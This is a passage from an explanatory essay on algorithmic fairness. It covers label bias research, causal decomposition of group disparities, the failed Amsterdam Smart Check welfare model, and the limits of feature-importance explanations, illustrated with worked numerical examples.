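Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested the common explanation that models are unfair because they have too little data about minorities. They damaged the training data of seven datasets in controlled ways. In one, the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. With the undamaged data, the share of high earners it recognised was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened this gap only to 9 points. Mislabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low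 earners widened it to 21 points, and mislabelling all of them widened it to 55.

Removing every woman also raised the gap to 21 points, but in most of the other datasets even removing the whole disadvantaged group made little difference. Wrong labels did the most damage when other features revealed who belonged to the group. A model that can identify women from those features can wrongly learn that women earn little, while in a model that can't, the errors affect predictions for men too.

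More data can do harm if the labels are wrong. When 20% of the favourable labels were wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training sometimes produced a smaller gap than including it, although many of these differences were within the margin of error. The experiment treats the original labels as correct. In the COMPAS data, that means trusting records of reoffending, which depend partly on whom the police arrest.

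Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" that measures how well the data represents each group, how strongly other features reveal group membership, and whether the labels seem biased. To check the labels, they train a model and test whether it separates favourable cases from unfavourable ones less well for the disadvantaged group. This check would miss the fault in the hospital example, because the one-line model ranks every high-cost patient above every low-cost patient, whichever group they belong to. Only someone who compared cost with illness would notice the fault.

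Another approach is to write the suspected source into the training. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, express it as a logical rule with a probability. For example, suppose that 80% of a certain type of applicant from a poor neighbourhood would repay a loan, but past loan officers wrongly refused 10% of those who would. The records then show approvals for 72%. A developer who assumes the right error rate can recover the true figure:

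0.72 / (1 − 0.10) = 0.80

A developer who assumes that officers wrongly refused 20% would get 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90, which is too high. In the actual method, a neural network makes the prediction, the rule converts it into the biased label that the records would show, and training adjusts the network until the converted labels match the recorded ones.

In simulations with the right assumptions, this method produced models almost as accurate and fair as those trained on unbiased data. When the groups also differed for legitimate reasons, it preserved that difference, whereas methods that enforce equal approval rates erased it along with the bias. Small errors in the assumed rate did little harm. But someone has to supply the rate, from background knowledge or from cases where both the biased and the correct label are known, and a bank rarely has such cases among the people it refused.

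Real differences caused by injustice are harder still. If people missed repayments because discrimination had lowered their incomes, the records are accurate. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest predicting what would happen in a world without the discrimination. This requires guessing what people would have earned, and a bank that lends on that basis still has to collect repayments in this world. It might accept the losses, or a government might guarantee the loans. Either would be a policy decision, which the bank should not present as a correction of faulty data.

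### Testing one explanation against another

Researchers can sometimes find the source of a bias by experiment. Models that outline breast tumours on scans tend to do worse for younger women, and people usually attribute this to denser breast tissue. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) tested other explanations on a dataset of 1,506 patients. The dataset has two outlines for each patient, one by experts and one by an automated tool.

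They trained models on equal numbers of patients from three age groups. They then scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well its outlines overlapped with the experts', and calculated the gap between the scores for the best and worst age groups.

| Training data | Gap |
|---|---|
| Expert outlines | 0.040 |
| Expert outlines, with the same mix of easy and hard cases at each age | 0.036 |
| Automated outlines | 0.066 |

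Balancing the easy and hard cases made little difference, so younger women's results were not worse simply because more of their cases were hard. Training on the automated outlines, which were less accurate for younger women, widened the gap by 66%. Parikh and colleagues also replaced only the cases where the automated outline was good, one age group at a time. They report no meaningful effect, though the gap rose to 0.057 in one of these two tests.

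They conclude that tumours in younger women are harder for a model to learn because they differ in kind from those in older women. In support, they found that the younger women's tumours were on average 66% larger and varied more. The conclusion rests partly on ruling out other sources of the bias, so one that nobody tested could still be responsible. Even so, the experiment gives a hospital a good reason not to rely on rebalancing its cases.

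An auditor who tests outcomes against faulty labels can also get the size of a disparity wrong, even without misreading the model. When Parikh and colleagues scored the first model against the automated outlines instead of the experts', the gap appeared to be 0.056, 40% too large. They call this a "biased ruler".

In other cases, misjudging the source of a bias can make a correction harm the people it should help. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then created biased labels by adding points for men and subtracting points for women. Models trained on these labels read the applications as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. The embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, and when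 the added bias was largest, the models put almost no women in the top 20%.

Before adding any bias, Isley and colleagues trained a model on the original scores. It rated applications about 0.6 points higher when the researchers rewrote them to seem female. The admissions officers' scores showed no significant gender difference once the researchers accounted for qualifications in detail, even though the model's behavior looks like the result of a bias against men in the admissions process. They think the embeddings missed some qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute.

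A standard correction scores a male and a female version of each application and averages the two. Here it penalised women by removing an apparent advantage that reflected real qualifications. It selected fewer women and a weaker class than the method Isley and colleagues propose.

That method replaces the embeddings with 396 criteria that admissions staff consider relevant, such as past coursework and work experience. A language model scores each application on these criteria. The hospital example shows why this can work even with a bad target. If the hospital predicted cost from the number of conditions alone, it would predict $1,700 per condition for everyone, the average of the two groups. The ranking would then match need, because the model would lack the information to learn the difference in spending.

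The criteria contained little information about gender, and models that used them selected the most balanced and highest-scoring classes. But they protect less against a bias that favours one of them. In a simulation where the labels were biased towards degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men had, the quality of the class fell as the bias grew. The method makes it less important to know how biased the labels are, but people still have to decide which criteria should count.

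### Dividing a disparity into causal paths

If several sources contribute to a disparity, researchers may try to measure each one's share. Causal decomposition divides the difference between two groups into three parts:

- The direct effect is the part that remains when group membership changes and everything else in the analysis stays the same.
- The indirect effect passes through things that group membership influences, such as credit history.
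- The spurious effect comes from things that differ between the groups but that membership doesn't cause, such as the applicants' ages.

Suppose a bank refuses 20% of men and 29% of women. Here are invented figures for the steps between them.

| Applicants | Refused |
|---|---|
| Men as they are | 20% |
| The same men if the bank treated them as women but their credit histories stayed the same | 23% |
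| The same men if they also had the credit histories they would have had as women | 31% |
| Women as they are | 29% |

Each effect is the difference between one row and the next:

direct = 23 − 20 = 3 points

indirect = 31 − 23 = 8 points

spurious = 29 − 31 = −2 points

The effects add up to the full 9-point gap because the middle rows cancel. The spurious effect is negative because the women who applied were older on average, and this bank refuses older applicants less often. Removing sex from the model would address only the 3 points. The 8 points come from women's shorter credit histories, which leaves open why those histories are shorter and whether the bank should rely on them so heavily.

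Nobody can observe the two middle rows, so researchers estimate them by comparing people who are alike in other measured ways. This works only if the researchers have correctly assumed what causes what. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) acknowledges that people have to supply these assumptions.

Plečko used the method to compare American survey data with the output of ten language models. In the survey, the direct effect of belonging to a minority (here, being Black or Hispanic) raised the rate of diabetes by 5.7 percentage points. The indirect effect, through education, income, weight and exercise, raised it by another 2.7 points. The minority respondents were younger, which lowered it by 5.2 points. The total difference was therefore 3.2 points, smaller than the direct effect alone.

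When the language model Qwen 3.5 27B generated the people and their circumstances, the direct effect became −1.8 and the indirect effect −6.3, so both had the wrong sign. In the output of another model, Gemma 3 27B, the direct effect of belonging to a minority raised monthly marijuana use by 4.3 points, but in the survey it lowered use by 3.8 points. A user who compared only the overall rates would not know which of the model's associations caused the error.

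A direct effect can be easy to misread. The 5.7 points for diabetes include every influence that the researcher left out of the analysis, such as the quality of medical care, so they do not show that race itself causes the disease. A decomposition alone also would not have found the fault in the health-care algorithm. It could have divided up the difference in predicted costs, but someone would still have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

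### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some philosophers think this type of analysis rests on a mistake. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments with fewer places per applicant.

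In the usual causal diagram, sex affects admission along two paths, one direct and one through the choice of department. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats the direct path as discrimination. To separate the two, one must be able to imagine changing one path while leaving the other unchanged, a condition called modularity.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex and race meet this condition. In their view, being a woman is a social status, and many of its supposed effects are part of what the status consists of. If these include expectations about what women should study, then a method that removes those expectations no longer measures the effect of sex as people know it. Only a physical trait would remain, without the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. They would first describe what makes up the social group and then argue about what would be fair to its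 members.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, argue that race can be a cause even if it is socially constructed. They compare race with colour. Suppose a bird learns to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson object. The object's redness caused the peck, although nobody could change its redness without also changing its shade. It would be a mistake to put "red" and "crimson" in one causal diagram as if they were separate causes. Race can likewise be a summary of more detailed facts about a person's appearance, ancestry and social position, and a change in those facts can cause worse treatment.

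The comparison works only if it doesn't matter much how the change is made. Any change from a shade of red to a shade of blue stops the bird from pecking, but different ways of changing someone's race might affect an employer differently. Researchers who change the name on a CV from Greg to Jamal assume that this has the same effect as changing the applicant's race. Mossé and colleagues say that others may challenge this assumption. Other philosophers and social scientists avoid the problem by saying that the cause is the employer's perception of race, or a signal of race such as a name.

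In their reply, Mossé and colleagues seem to defend the idea that race can cause worse treatment successfully. But they agree that researchers must make value judgements about what to change and what to hold fixed, so a decomposition still isn't neutral. A bank that reports a direct effect of 3 points should therefore say what it held fixed. If it held part-time work fixed, for example, the figure already excludes some of what women may be complaining about.

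### Acting before anyone knows the cause

If explaining a bias were required before using any remedy, people could suffer while researchers argued about the cause. A bank that wrongly refuses twice as many women as men shouldn't wait years for researchers to agree on the history of women's credit. The health-care case is encouraging because the new target removed most of the measured bias before anyone had settled why Black patients received less care.

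Strictly requiring an explanation might also encourage confident guesses. Isley and colleagues discuss an Amazon hiring algorithm that penalised CVs containing words such as "women's". They point out that the penalty could come from biased hiring decisions in the training data, which is the usual explanation, or from the model lacking information about relevant qualifications that differed between men and women. If Amazon had been forced to name a single cause, it might have named the wrong one. It would be more useful for an organisation to disclose which possible sources of bias it tested, what it found, and which explanations remain open.

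Another objection is that correcting an outcome may be right whatever caused it. A university might want more students from poor families without first calculating how much of the gap comes from bad schools. Some organisations adjust their data mainly to reduce a disparity, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted the records behind its welfare model. They may not need to know the cause to justify that aim, but they still need a sound measure of whether they have succeeded. For the health-care algorithm, flag rates would have been a bad measure, and illness was a much better one.

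The third step of the argument is therefore too strong. People can judge a remedy without knowing everything that caused a bias if they have a trustworthy measure that doesn't share the model's fault. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with diagnoses and laboratory tests, and they could use the same records to check the new target. Where no such measure exists, as in hiring or admissions, people depend much more on an explanation of how the labels were produced.

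Structural explanations may also let particular people escape blame. If centuries of racism explain an algorithm's output, it can seem that nobody at the company did anything wrong. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* divides the failure among three groups. Data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a target based on cost. Compliance teams may not have known how to check for disparities. Doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment. Each group could cite what it didn't know as an excuse.

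They also point to decisions. The manufacturer chose cost as the target, and health systems chose to rely on the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable and note that it was standard in the industry, so heavy blame may be unfair. But Baum and colleagues draw a distinction under which a company can be answerable without being to blame, and this one could have compared its scores with patients' health before selling them. Now that the study is public, a company that ranks patients by cost alone can no longer say it could not have known. A structural explanation is more useful for accountability if it also names the decision that brought the inequality into the model and who can change it.

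## Why did an explainable, debiased welfare model still fail in Amsterdam?

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city chose a type of model that people can read, consulted welfare recipients, tested for bias and corrected some of the bias it found. In a trial on real applicants, the model showed a different bias, and the city abandoned it.

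### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint story by Lighthouse Reports and two other newsrooms. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

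Amsterdam also wanted to avoid another scandal. The national government had resigned in 2021 over its false accusations of childcare benefit fraud against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's own guide for people who build models, describes understandability as often key to preventing discrimination and warns about proxies.

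### One curve per feature

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which is an intrinsically interpretable model. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, write it as a sum:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

E[y] is the predicted probability that an application is worth investigating, g converts it into log-odds, and β₀ is a constant. Each f is a curve that assigns points to the values of one feature. Training builds the curves in many tiny steps, adjusting one curve at a time and cycling through the features so that their order doesn't matter. A finished curve works as a lookup table. Unlike a weight in logistic regression, a curve can bend, so a third address might add many points and a fourth none. The method can also add terms for pairs of features.

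Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age. Here are invented points for one applicant.

| Part of the sum | Points |
|---|---|
| Constant | −0.2 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.4 |
| Earlier welfare application | +0.3 |
| Assets of €4,000 | −0.1 |
| The other 12 features together | −0.1 |
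| Total | +0.3 |

Log-odds of 0.3 correspond to a probability of 57%. Smart Check flagged scores above 56%, so it would flag this applicant. If she had only one address, worth −0.1 points, her total would be −0.2 and her score 45%, so it would not flag her.

A model can be this readable without losing much accuracy. On data about who earns more than $50,000 a year, Nori and colleagues' model gave a random high earner a higher score than a random low earner 92.8% of the time. The best black box they tried did equally well, and logistic regression reached 90.7%.

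Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, doubt that such a model is explainable to the people it selects. Adding up the points is easy, but complex statistics determine how many points each value gets. The applicant above could learn that her three addresses added 0.4 points to her score. If she asked why, the city could say only that, in its records, people with three addresses had more often needed investigation. Meuwese and colleagues also found it unclear why the city had not considered simpler rules.

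### Records of past suspicion

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective interpretation.

The records also covered only people whom someone had already chosen to investigate. Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch applicants make mistakes equally often, but caseworkers refer Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker evidence. A larger share of the investigations into Dutch applicants will then find nothing, and a model trained on the results will rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier. None of the 15 curves would reveal this bias, because they would describe the records correctly.

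### Approval from experts, objections from recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, called on the city to stop. Since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the council thought processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of year of birth and to the lack of democratic control.

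The developers removed age and some other features but continued the project. The City of Amsterdam's own account presents this as successful participation. The council had influenced the choice of features, but its main request was to end the project, and it had no power to enforce that. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

### The first test

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators then re-examined the people it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model, using the four measures from the loan example.

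| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

On the first three measures, non-Dutch applicants did worse. On the last, Dutch applicants did. One can work out why from the figures themselves. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate cancels out the wrongful flags and leaves the share of the group with nothing to investigate:

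non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3%

Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 53.0%

The labels marked 59.7% of the non-Dutch group and 47.0% of the Dutch group as worth investigating. We can use these base rates to reconstruct the counts for every 1,000 people.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Missed | 243 | 261 |
| Correctly left alone | 226 | 393 |

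The model wrongly flagged more people in the non-Dutch group, but it also correctly flagged so many more that a smaller share of the group's flags were wrong. The group's false positive rate was still much higher, because it had more wrongful flags among fewer people with nothing to investigate (403 against 530).

Base rates this high probably describe the city's test cases rather than welfare applicants in general. They also depend on the investigators' labels. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 354 correct flags were mistakes, and the model was more biased than the table suggests.

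### Which measures can be equal at once

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that each group should carry the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency.

When base rates differ, equalizing the false positive share rules out equal false positive rates, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose the city had brought the false positive share to exactly 15% in both groups. The false positive rate would be 15 / 40.3 = 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 15 / 53.0 = 28% for Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant who should not be flagged would still be 31% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position. The other measures could all be equal. If the model also flagged 40% of each group, the false discovery rate would be 37.5%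 in both.

As in the loan example, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once when base rates differ. But a better model can reduce bias on several measures together, contrary to Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing it on one always increases it on another. For example, if a new model correctly flagged 80 more Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged 30 fewer non-Dutch ones for every 1,000 people in each group, all four gaps would shrink.

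| Gap between the groups | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 points | 7.5 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 10.6 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |

Some of the conflict may also have come from the unusual test cases, because the two measures give nearly the same result when most applicants have nothing to investigate. If only 10% of non-Dutch and 8% of Dutch applicants had something to investigate, equal false positive shares would make an innocent non-Dutch applicant's risk of being flagged just 2% higher than an innocent Dutch applicant's, not 31%.

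### Reweighting the records

To correct the first model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse.

One way to choose such weights is to make the groups' base rates match. Suppose 600 of 1,000 past non-Western cases were worth investigating, compared with 470 of 1,000 Western cases. The average is 535, so each non-Western case worth investigating gets a weight of 535 / 600 = 0.89, and each Western case worth investigating gets a weight of 535 / 470 = 1.14. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so proxies for nationality are much less useful to the model.

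On the first test's applications, debiasing gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had tried to correct only differences linked to nationality and migration.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. The debiasing method also adjusts the data in the same way whether non-Western applicants made more mistakes, caseworkers investigated them more selectively, or investigators judged them more harshly.

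### The pilot

The city had reason to be confident in the corrected model. It had found that its caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, with women and Dutch nationals more likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

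In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. According to the journalists, it also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs.

The city's account is more favorable, describing the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. But if flags rose and their accuracy barely changed, false positives must have risen too, so the two accounts conflict unless they count false positives differently. Reports also differ on what the pilot could compare. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, leaving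 the city nothing to compare it with.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. He would have liked another year to work on it.

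### Why the bias may have reversed

Reweighting alone can't explain why the model later turned out to be biased against women. The city had reweighted it in favour of non-Western applicants but had made no correction for gender, and in the earlier test the reweighted model was still biased against men. Since the same model produced both results, something else probably changed, or chance played a part.

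The cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. The model had learned from cases in which more than half the people needed investigation, so it scored ordinary applicants too high. This would explain the extra flags, which a higher cut-off would have reduced. Lighthouse Reports thinks it explains the reversal less well. The low cut-off could still have contributed if the two groups' scores were spread differently, because the group with more wrongful flags at one cut-off may have fewer at another.

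The applicants may also have changed. The city had tested the corrected model on applications from 2021 and early 2022, and correcting bias for one set of applicants may not correct it for the next. Or investigators may have judged cases differently in the pilot, where investigations had real consequences, unlike in the first test. A flag counts as wrongful only if an investigator finds nothing worth pursuing. If investigators were more likely to see a problem in a non-Dutch applicant's file, fewer flags against non-Dutch applicants would count as mistakes, and the model would look biased against Dutch applicants.

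Chance could plausibly explain at least part of the result. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and about 98 women (12.2%), a relative difference of 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −1 to +5 percentage points, so there might be no real difference. If wrongful flags were twice as common, at 20% and 24.4%, the interval would lie just above zero and chance would be a weaker explanation.

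The data the city released are not enough to choose between these explanations. European privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so it supplied counts for one characteristic at a time. These counts do not show how migrant women fared, how scores were spread within each group, or how a different cut-off would have changed the results. The city also could not reproduce its own split between training and test cases. Because investigators concentrated on flagged applications, nobody knows how many problems the model missed.

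### What each safeguard contributed

The readable model made Smart Check easier to discuss. Officials could explain to the Participation Council which factors it used, and journalists could invent an applicant and see how the score changed. But the council needed only a list of the features to object to the use of year of birth, and the city could have published that list for a black box too. No account of the project describes anyone discovering any of the biases from the model's curves.

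Through outcome testing, the city found the model's bias against non-Dutch applicants by counting wrongful flags in each group, and it found the reversed bias the same way. It could do this because it knew applicants' nationality and gender and had paid investigators to check the flags. It had also tested its caseworkers, which gave it a standard of comparison. The weakness was that a good result on old applications had seemed conclusive.

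Disclosure helped reporters find a bias that the city's tests had missed. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over at once. Later, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes, the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real records, and the reporters got back the totals. From these, they found that applicants with children, a group the city had not examined, were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The arrangement depends on trusting the city to return honest totals, but outsiders rarely get even this much access. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems.

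None of this would have protected applicants if the city had ignored the results. It had set up the project as a trial that could fail, and Groot Wassink said afterwards that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop the project 20 months before it did, for reasons that did not depend on the pilot's results.

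When the city stopped using the model, applicants went back to being assessed by caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. In a 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a new trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to learn whether bias affects enforcement. Random checks would also have given Smart Check a sample of cases that weren't selected because of suspicion, which it lacked, but investigators would still have had to agree on what made a case worth investigating.

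## When is an explanation good evidence that a model is fair?

Amsterdam's officials could read every curve in Smart Check, yet people discovered its biases only when they counted wrongful flags. Most organisations use models that are too complex to read, so they show a regulator or a board a post-hoc explanation instead, such as a plot or a ranking of features. The strength of this evidence depends on how faithful the explanation is to the model and on what it measures, since even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave out what matters for fairness.

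DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored students with a rule so simple that a list of its features explained it completely. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), from 2012 to 2023 DUO gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. The rule did not use ethnicity, but it still contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and the government apologised in 2024. People needed statistics on whom the rule affected to see the problem.

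### What a plot averages away

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's output varies with one feature, on average. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) gives the formula, which it credits to Friedman (2001):

PD(x) = E[f(x, Z)] = ∫ f(x, z) p(z) dz

Here f is the model, x is a value of the chosen feature, z is a combination of values for all the other features, and p(z) is how common that combination is. In practice, an analyst sets the chosen feature to x in everyone's record, leaves the rest of each record alone, runs the model and averages the n outputs:

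PD(x) ≈ (1/n) Σ f(x, zᵢ)

Repeating this for each value of x produces the curve. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, and its model sets these yearly premiums.

| Age | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | £800 | £400 | £600 |
| 45 | £600 | £600 | £600 |
| 65 | £400 | £800 | £600 |

A woman of 65 pays twice as much as a woman of 25, but the partial dependence plot is a flat line at £600, so the insurer might report that age has no effect on its prices. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) warns that opposite effects can cancel out in this way. One remedy is to draw a separate line for each customer, called an individual conditional expectation curve. The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains. Here half the curves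 would slope up and half down.

### Customers who don't exist

Averaging causes another problem when features are correlated. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance pricing, described it in a 2026 article for the Wharton School. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are 25 and have driven for 5 years, and the other half are 65 and have driven for 45. Setting everyone's age to 25 turns the older half into 25-year-olds who have driven for 45 years.

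| | 5 years of driving | 45 years of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Age 25 | £900 | £500 (no such customers) |
| Age 65 | £700 (no such customers) | £500 |

The plot averages each row, which gives £700 at age 25 and £600 at age 65. It shows a £100 gap, but the younger customers pay £400 more.

The insurer could reply that £100 is the effect of age alone and that experience accounts for the rest, but half of the figures behind that amount are the model's predictions for imaginary people who aren't in its data. Another model could charge each real customer the same price as this one does but make different predictions for the imaginary people, and its plot might be flat or very steep.

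*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that when features have a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence relies on combinations of values that almost never occur. The paper suggests that this is less of a problem for models built from decision trees, because their predictions for unusual combinations stay within the range they learned from real ones, but it did not test this directly.

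These errors can happen by accident, but people can also deliberately make an explanation look neutral while the model's decisions remain biased.

### What the weight on race or sex shows

People who check a model for bias often rank its features and feel reassured if the protected attribute comes near the bottom. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that when a model is linear and its features are independent of one another, checking whether the protected attribute has a SHAP value of zero is an exact test of equal treatment.

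Real features are rarely independent, and the same paper gives a counterexample. Let z be the protected attribute, and suppose that another feature, x, determines it through z = x². The model is:

f = β₀ + β₁x

The model gives z no weight. But if x is always 0 or 1, then z equals x, and everyone in one group scores β₁ more than everyone in the other. Ceccon and colleagues add that several features can together act as a proxy. For example, the many page visits in a person's browsing history can reveal their gender, even if no single visit would.

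*FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for finding bias in neural networks, reports a case like this on data about who earns more than $50,000 a year. Race had an average SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, where 1 means equal rates. The tool trains its own network rather than examining the user's, so this finding may not apply to a model that a company uses.

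Deleting the attribute doesn't solve the problem either. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. These are the false positive rates of the most accurate model.

| | Black patients | White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race as an input | 56.9% | 30.1% | 26.8 points |
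| Without race | 47.5% | 31.9% | 15.6 points |

Removing race narrowed the gap by less than half and hardly affected accuracy. Proxies for race may explain some of the remaining gap, and so may a difference between the groups in how many patients stayed in treatment.

A large weight on race, however, does not prove that a model is unfair. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a model that predicts colorectal cancer partly from reported family history, which varied in quality by race. In an invented version of this case, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a family history of the disease. In both groups, 10% of people with a family history will develop cancer, compared with 4% of those without one. Half of the family histories in group B go unreported.

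| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with no reported family history | 800 | 900 |
| Those who actually have one | 0 | 100 |
| Future cancers among people with no reported history | 32 (4.0%) | 42 (4.7%) |

A model that ignores group would give all 1,700 of these people a risk of 4.4%, which is too low for group B. A model that uses group can correct for the missing reports. In the real study, including race improved the predictions and raised the share of Black participants among those the model rated high-risk. Better data on family history would be preferable, but until a hospital has it, removing race could deprive Black patients of screening.

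*Null importance* (2026) treats each measure of fairness as a different sense in which the protected attribute should be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires that knowing a person's group doesn't help us guess the model's prediction. Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction stay the same if we change the person's group along with whatever that change would cause. A weight shows only whether the model uses the attribute directly, which isn't enough to determine whether the model meets either requirement.

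### One decision, several explanations

Rudin's argument for simple models relies on the Rashomon effect, the fact that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. This effect also makes explanations harder to rely on. Equally accurate models may disagree about a person, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that someone refused by one model has grounds to question the refusal if another would approve them. The models may also reach the same decision using different features, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes. If a bank retrains its model, last year's explanation may therefore no longer apply, even if every decision stays the same.

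Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that this limits any ranking of features. Suppose that income and the ratio of debt to income carry almost the same information. One training run produces a model that leans on income, and another run, which differs only in its random starting point, produces one that leans on the ratio. We might want a ranking to be:

- faithful, so that it puts first whichever feature the model relies on more
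- stable, so that it stays the same when the bank retrains the model
- complete, so that it always puts one feature above the other

A faithful and complete ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it isn't stable. A computer has checked the proof.

If two features are interchangeable, their order of importance can flip in half of all retraining runs. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. An auditor who asks whether a model relies more on postcode than on income might therefore get an answer that depends on chance. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. This is a sensible way to study what a training method tends to produce, but the average may be a poor description of the one model used to refuse the applicant.

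Explanations can conflict even for a single model. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applied four explanation methods to one prediction that a patient had diabetes. One method ranked a family history score as the most important feature, while SHAP ranked glucose first. The patient's body mass index counted against diabetes according to SHAP but in favour of it according to LIME.

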